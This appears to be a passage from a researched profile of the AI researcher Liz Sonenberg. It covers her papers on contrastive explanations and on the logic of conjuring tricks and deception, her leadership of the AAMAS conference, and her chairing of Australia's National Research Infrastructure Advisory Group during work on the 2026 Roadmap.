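Sonenberg's other journal article from 2025, *Improving Tactical Decision-Making Through Multiobjective Contrastive Explanations*, returns to the contrastive questions of the 2017 paper. Multiobjective decisions involve several aims that may conflict. For instance, if a navigation system recommends a longer route for a patrol boat, a contrastive explanation might be that the shorter route would save ten minutes but pass too close to another vessel.

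Two studies by other researchers suggest when contrastive explanations are useful. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 628 people. Contrastive explanations improved participants' ability to make decisions on their own more than one-sided explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), an exploratory study with experienced mariners, found contrastive explanations valuable when several ships were involved. In simpler encounters, they could add to the mariners' workload, and seeing the ship's planned path was often enough.

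The title of her 2026 grant project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggests she is still interested in causal explanation, the subject of the StarCraft study. In theories of causation, an intervention means changing one factor to see what else changes.

### How a trick creates a false belief

Sonenberg studied conjuring tricks with Wally Smith and Frank Dignum in *The construction of impossibility* (2016), a logic-based analysis published in *Frontiers in Psychology*. A conjuring trick depends on a false belief, unlike an explanation, which should leave people with true ones.

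A simple vanishing-coin trick shows why logic is a suitable tool:

1. The magician holds up a coin in the right hand. The spectator believes that the coin is there, which is true.
2. The magician seems to pass the coin to the left hand but secretly keeps it in the right. The spectator now believes that the coin is in the left hand, which is false.
3. The left hand stays closed. The spectator reasons that nothing has left it, so the coin must still be inside. The reasoning is sound, but it starts from a false belief.
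4. The left hand opens and is empty.

The spectator now has three beliefs that cannot all be true: the coin went into the left hand, it did not come out, and it is not there. Giving up the first would solve the puzzle, but the spectator thinks they saw the coin go in. The trick looks impossible only while the spectator holds this false belief, because a spectator who suspects the transfer was faked will look at the other hand.

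The magician also has to track what the spectator believes, so this is a case of nested belief. An epistemic planner could likewise aim to make someone believe that an unlocked door is locked, if some action would change the person's belief without changing the door. Planning of this kind is a natural starting point for a theory of deception, and the University of Melbourne lists a 2018 research grant of Sonenberg's called *A Computational Theory of Strategic Deception*.

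A 2021 conference paper, *The Role of Environments in Affording Deceptive Behaviour*, draws what its subtitle calls preliminary insights from stage magic. An environment "affords" an action when it makes the action possible. In a coin trick, the magician's fingers hide the coin from a spectator in front, but a mirror behind the magician could reveal it. The trick's success therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the magician's skill.

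### Her own views on people and AI

All of these papers have several authors, so their conclusions are not Sonenberg's alone. She gave her own perspective in *Agents and Humans: Trajectories and Perspectives* (Sonenberg, 2024), a keynote at the 2024 AAMAS conference, the main yearly meeting on agents and multi-agent systems. According to the abstract, she drew on her own and others' experience of studying groups of people and agents, and reflected on how the conference's research topics had changed over more than 20 years and on some challenges for human-centred AI.

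Her profile at The Conversation similarly describes the unifying theme of her research as the design and construction of intelligent systems, with a focus on how people interact with machines and what this means for human decisions. Pursuit, a University of Melbourne website, also links her to an article on how drones will change everyday life. The keynote abstract and the two profiles do not mention catastrophic risks from AI or how governments should regulate it.

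## What has she done for the agents community and for research policy?

Sonenberg has helped run AAMAS, the conference where she gave her 2024 keynote, and has sat on the committee of a long-term study of how AI affects society. She also advises the Australian government on shared research facilities.

### Running the agents conference

AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, began in 2002, when three existing conferences merged. Its sponsor is a non-profit, the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), according to IFAAMAS's *The 10th International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*. Computer scientists publish much of their work as conference papers, so proceedings like those of AAMAS serve a purpose that journals serve in many other fields.

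Sonenberg co-edited the proceedings of the third conference, held in New York in 2004. In 2011 she and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, were general co-chairs of the tenth, in Taipei. General chairs oversee the event as a whole, and programme chairs choose the papers. The programme chairs that year, Kagan Tumer and Pınar Yolum, made the final decisions in agreement with the chairs of three special tracks, on robotics, virtual agents and innovative applications.

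The preface to the proceedings, IFAAMAS's *AAMAS 2011* (2011), gives an idea of the size of the job. Researchers submitted 575 papers, 338 of which (59%) had students as first authors. The organisers accepted 126 (22%) as full papers, with eight pages in the proceedings and a 20-minute talk, and another 123 as two-page abstracts. The most common main topic was teamwork, coalition formation and coordination, in which Sonenberg had worked since the early 1990s. It accounted for only 31 submissions, while distributed problem solving and game theory had 30 each. No single problem dominated the field by then, although the figures also depend on how finely the organisers divided the topics.

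The four chairs edited the Taipei proceedings. In 2012 they wrote the introduction to "Ten Years of AAMAS", a special issue of *AI Magazine*.

She also did editorial work in agent-based social simulation, a neighbouring field in which researchers study a society by simulating many interacting individuals. In 2004 she, Frank Dignum and Bruce Edmonds wrote the editorial for a special section of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* on what logic could contribute to such models. She and Dignum also wrote the section's opening discussion, arguing in favour of logic.

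In 2006 she was one of 26 computer scientists, including Barbara Grosz, who signed a one-page item in *Nature* about a report on computing. According to the item's title, the report crosses geographical barriers but "stumbles over gender".

### Expert studies of AI

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford University project that publishes occasional reports on how AI is affecting people and society. According to her STEM Women profile, Sonenberg was a member of the Standing Committee responsible for producing the project's next report. The profile is undated but was written while she was Pro Vice-Chancellor (Digital and Data).

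Her publication list also includes *Complex Operational Decision Making in Networked Systems of Humans and Machines*, a 2014 report from the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science and technology. Sonenberg lists it under a committee's name rather than those of individual authors. The committee's task was to review "data-to-decision" technologies worldwide. These technologies help people use incoming information to decide what to do. An emergency controller, for instance, might have drone footage, sensor readings and radio reports, and a few minutes to decide where to send the only free crew. The subject is close to Sonenberg's research on human-agent teams, but committees write such reports jointly, so the findings are not evidence of her personal views.

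### From the 2021 Roadmap to the Advisory Group

Sonenberg's largest public role is chairing a group on national research infrastructure, the Australian government's term for the equipment, facilities, services and skilled staff that researchers across the country share. One example of this infrastructure is the Australian National Fabrication Facility, whose chief executive was an early member of the group. The government is spending $4 billion on national research infrastructure between 2017 and 2029.

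About every five years since 2006, an expert group has written a roadmap that sets out what researchers will need over the next five to ten years. The 2016 roadmap named nine priority areas, which the government used to help direct a $2 billion, 12-year investment plan it announced in 2018, according to InnovationAus' *Govt to replace research infrastructure plan*.

In 2021, Sonenberg was one of six appointed members of the working group for the next infrastructure roadmap. Ziggy Switkowski, a former head of the telecommunications companies Telstra and Optus, chaired the group. It released a draft that November after consulting about 3,000 people who use the facilities or the research that relies on them. The draft recommended further investment and better engagement with the people who use the results, according to *Draft infrastructure roadmap highlights importance of data management and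 cross-disciplinary research* in Research Professional News.

The 2021 Roadmap also recommended a standing advisory group, because expert advice had until then come mainly from groups formed to write a particular roadmap. The new group would produce a workforce strategy and look for ways to integrate the country's 24 national facilities, according to Campus Morning Mail's *The Department of Education announces, just very quietly, the National Research Infrastructure*. The strategy was proposed because the facilities depend on specialised staff, who need job security and a chance to move between roles.

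The government announced the National Research Infrastructure Advisory Group in December 2022, with Sonenberg as chair. Lauren Stafford, another member of the 2021 working group, joined her. Both had helped write the recommendation that created the group, though ministers chose its members. The group first met on 1 February 2023. Sonenberg (2023), in *National Research Infrastructure Advisory Group holds inaugural meeting*, reported that members had discussed a plan for their first year that covered the areas in which the 2021 Roadmap had called for a "step change", the workforce strategy and engagement with industry.

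### What the group can decide

The group develops the roadmaps and advises on priorities, staffing, how facilities are governed and funded, and opportunities for other bodies to share the costs. The Australian Department of Education's *National Research Infrastructure (NRI) Advisory Group Terms of Reference* give it no power to make investment decisions.

If several universities needed a faster supercomputer, the group could name it as a priority in a roadmap, suggest running it alongside an existing machine, and point out that a state government might pay part of the cost. The group could not order the machine or promise funding.

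The group also has limited control over its own work. It can set up subcommittees and draft its annual work plan, but the Minister for Education has to agree to the plan. The education and industry ministers agree on the members, who serve for one to three years and meet up to four times a year. Up to five seats go to people who hold particular offices, such as Australia's Chief Scientist. Under the group's terms, the members should include some people who know the university research sector well, such as deputy and pro vice-chancellors. Sonenberg's posts at Melbourne gave her that background.

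### Is she still the chair?

In June 2026 the Australian Government's directory page *National Research Infrastructure (NRI) Advisory Group* listed the chair and eight ordinary seats as vacant. The eight ordinary seats were probably vacant because their members' terms had expired. In March 2025 the government appointed three new members and reappointed five others, all until December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Education's *New NRI Advisory Group members appointed* (2025). Sonenberg was to continue as chair, but the announcement gave no end date for her, so it doesn't explain why her seat was listed as vacant.

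Whatever the formal position was in June, she was chair of the group soon afterwards. The group met on 9 July and 9 September. The Australian Department of Education's *2026 NRI Roadmap Update* (2026) for August called her the chair and reported that she had recently met the Forum of Australian Chief Scientists, the directors of the national facilities' projects and the country's deputy vice-chancellors for research. The department's page for her meeting reports still named her as chair in late November.

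### How the 2026 Roadmap took shape

The Advisory Group is responsible for the next roadmap, and a subgroup of its members, the Expert Working Group, does the detailed work. Sonenberg also chairs this subgroup. Its other five members include Brian Schmidt, an astronomer who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. All five were among those whose terms had been due to end in December 2025.

The Australian Department of Education lists the main steps on its page for the 2026 Roadmap:

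| Stage | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Find out what researchers expect to need over 5–10 years | Opened February 2025; over 520 submissions |
| Issues Paper | Get more detailed views on selected topics | Published October 2025; over 280 submissions |
| Topic Reference Groups | Get specialist advice on a few areas before the draft | Began July 2026 |
| Exposure Draft | Show the public a preliminary version | Released 28 September 2026 |
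| Consultation on the draft | Collect responses for the working group to consider | Planned to last four to five weeks |
| Final Roadmap | Give the government advice to consider | Due by the end of November 2026 |

The roadmap is about a year behind its original schedule. The Australian Department of Education's process paper, *2026 National Research Infrastructure Roadmap*, scheduled a draft for the second half of 2025 and a final version by the end of that year, but the Issues Paper was still open for comment in December 2025.

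Two things may have contributed to the delay. The working group wanted to draw on a separate national review of research and development, and in September 2025 that review's panel was still reporting to the Advisory Group on its own consultations. The Advisory Group then went seven months without meeting. At its twelfth meeting, on 2 December 2025, it expected to meet again in early 2026, according to the Australian Department of Education's *National Research Infrastructure Advisory Group Meeting 12* (2025), but the thirteenth meeting was not held until July. The gap may be connected to changes in membership, since eight members' terms were due to end in December 2025.

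The emphasis of the consultation also changed. The Issues Paper had questions on five topics, none of them AI: Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander knowledge systems, the humanities, the infrastructure workforce, links with industry and the practical use of research, and new infrastructure. By July 2026, AI had one of the three Topic Reference Groups, according to that month's *2026 NRI Roadmap Update* (2026) from the Australian Department of Education. The other two covered digital infrastructure, and the humanities, arts and social sciences together with galleries, libraries, archives and museums.

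AI and computing also came up at the Advisory Group's July meeting. Officials from the industry department described progress on the government's National AI Plan, the new AI Safety Institute and support for bringing AI products to market through cooperative research centres. They also covered what the government expects of companies that build data centres and other AI infrastructure, including steps to give Australian researchers and industry better access to computing power. Sonenberg's report of the meeting, the Australian Department of Education's *National Research Infrastructure Advisory Group Meeting 13 (9 July 2026)* (2026), records members noting the growing importance of AI and advanced computing for future infrastructure, but no recommendation on any of these policies.

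Access to computing is as much an infrastructure question as an AI one. A university team that wants to train or test a large model needs many specialised chips for a limited time, and few departments could justify buying them for one project. A shared national facility spreads the cost, but someone has to decide how large it should be, who gets time on it and who pays the staff. The Advisory Group's remit includes governance, staffing and shared funding, but does not list the safety of the models.

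The group planned to review the Exposure Draft at its September meeting, before the public saw it. The department had aimed to publish the draft in mid-September but released it on the 28th. If the consultation lasted four to five weeks, it closed between 26 October and 2 November, which left the working group about a month to consider the responses and finish the Roadmap by the end-of-November deadline. In early December, the Australian Department of Education still described the submission to government as a future step.
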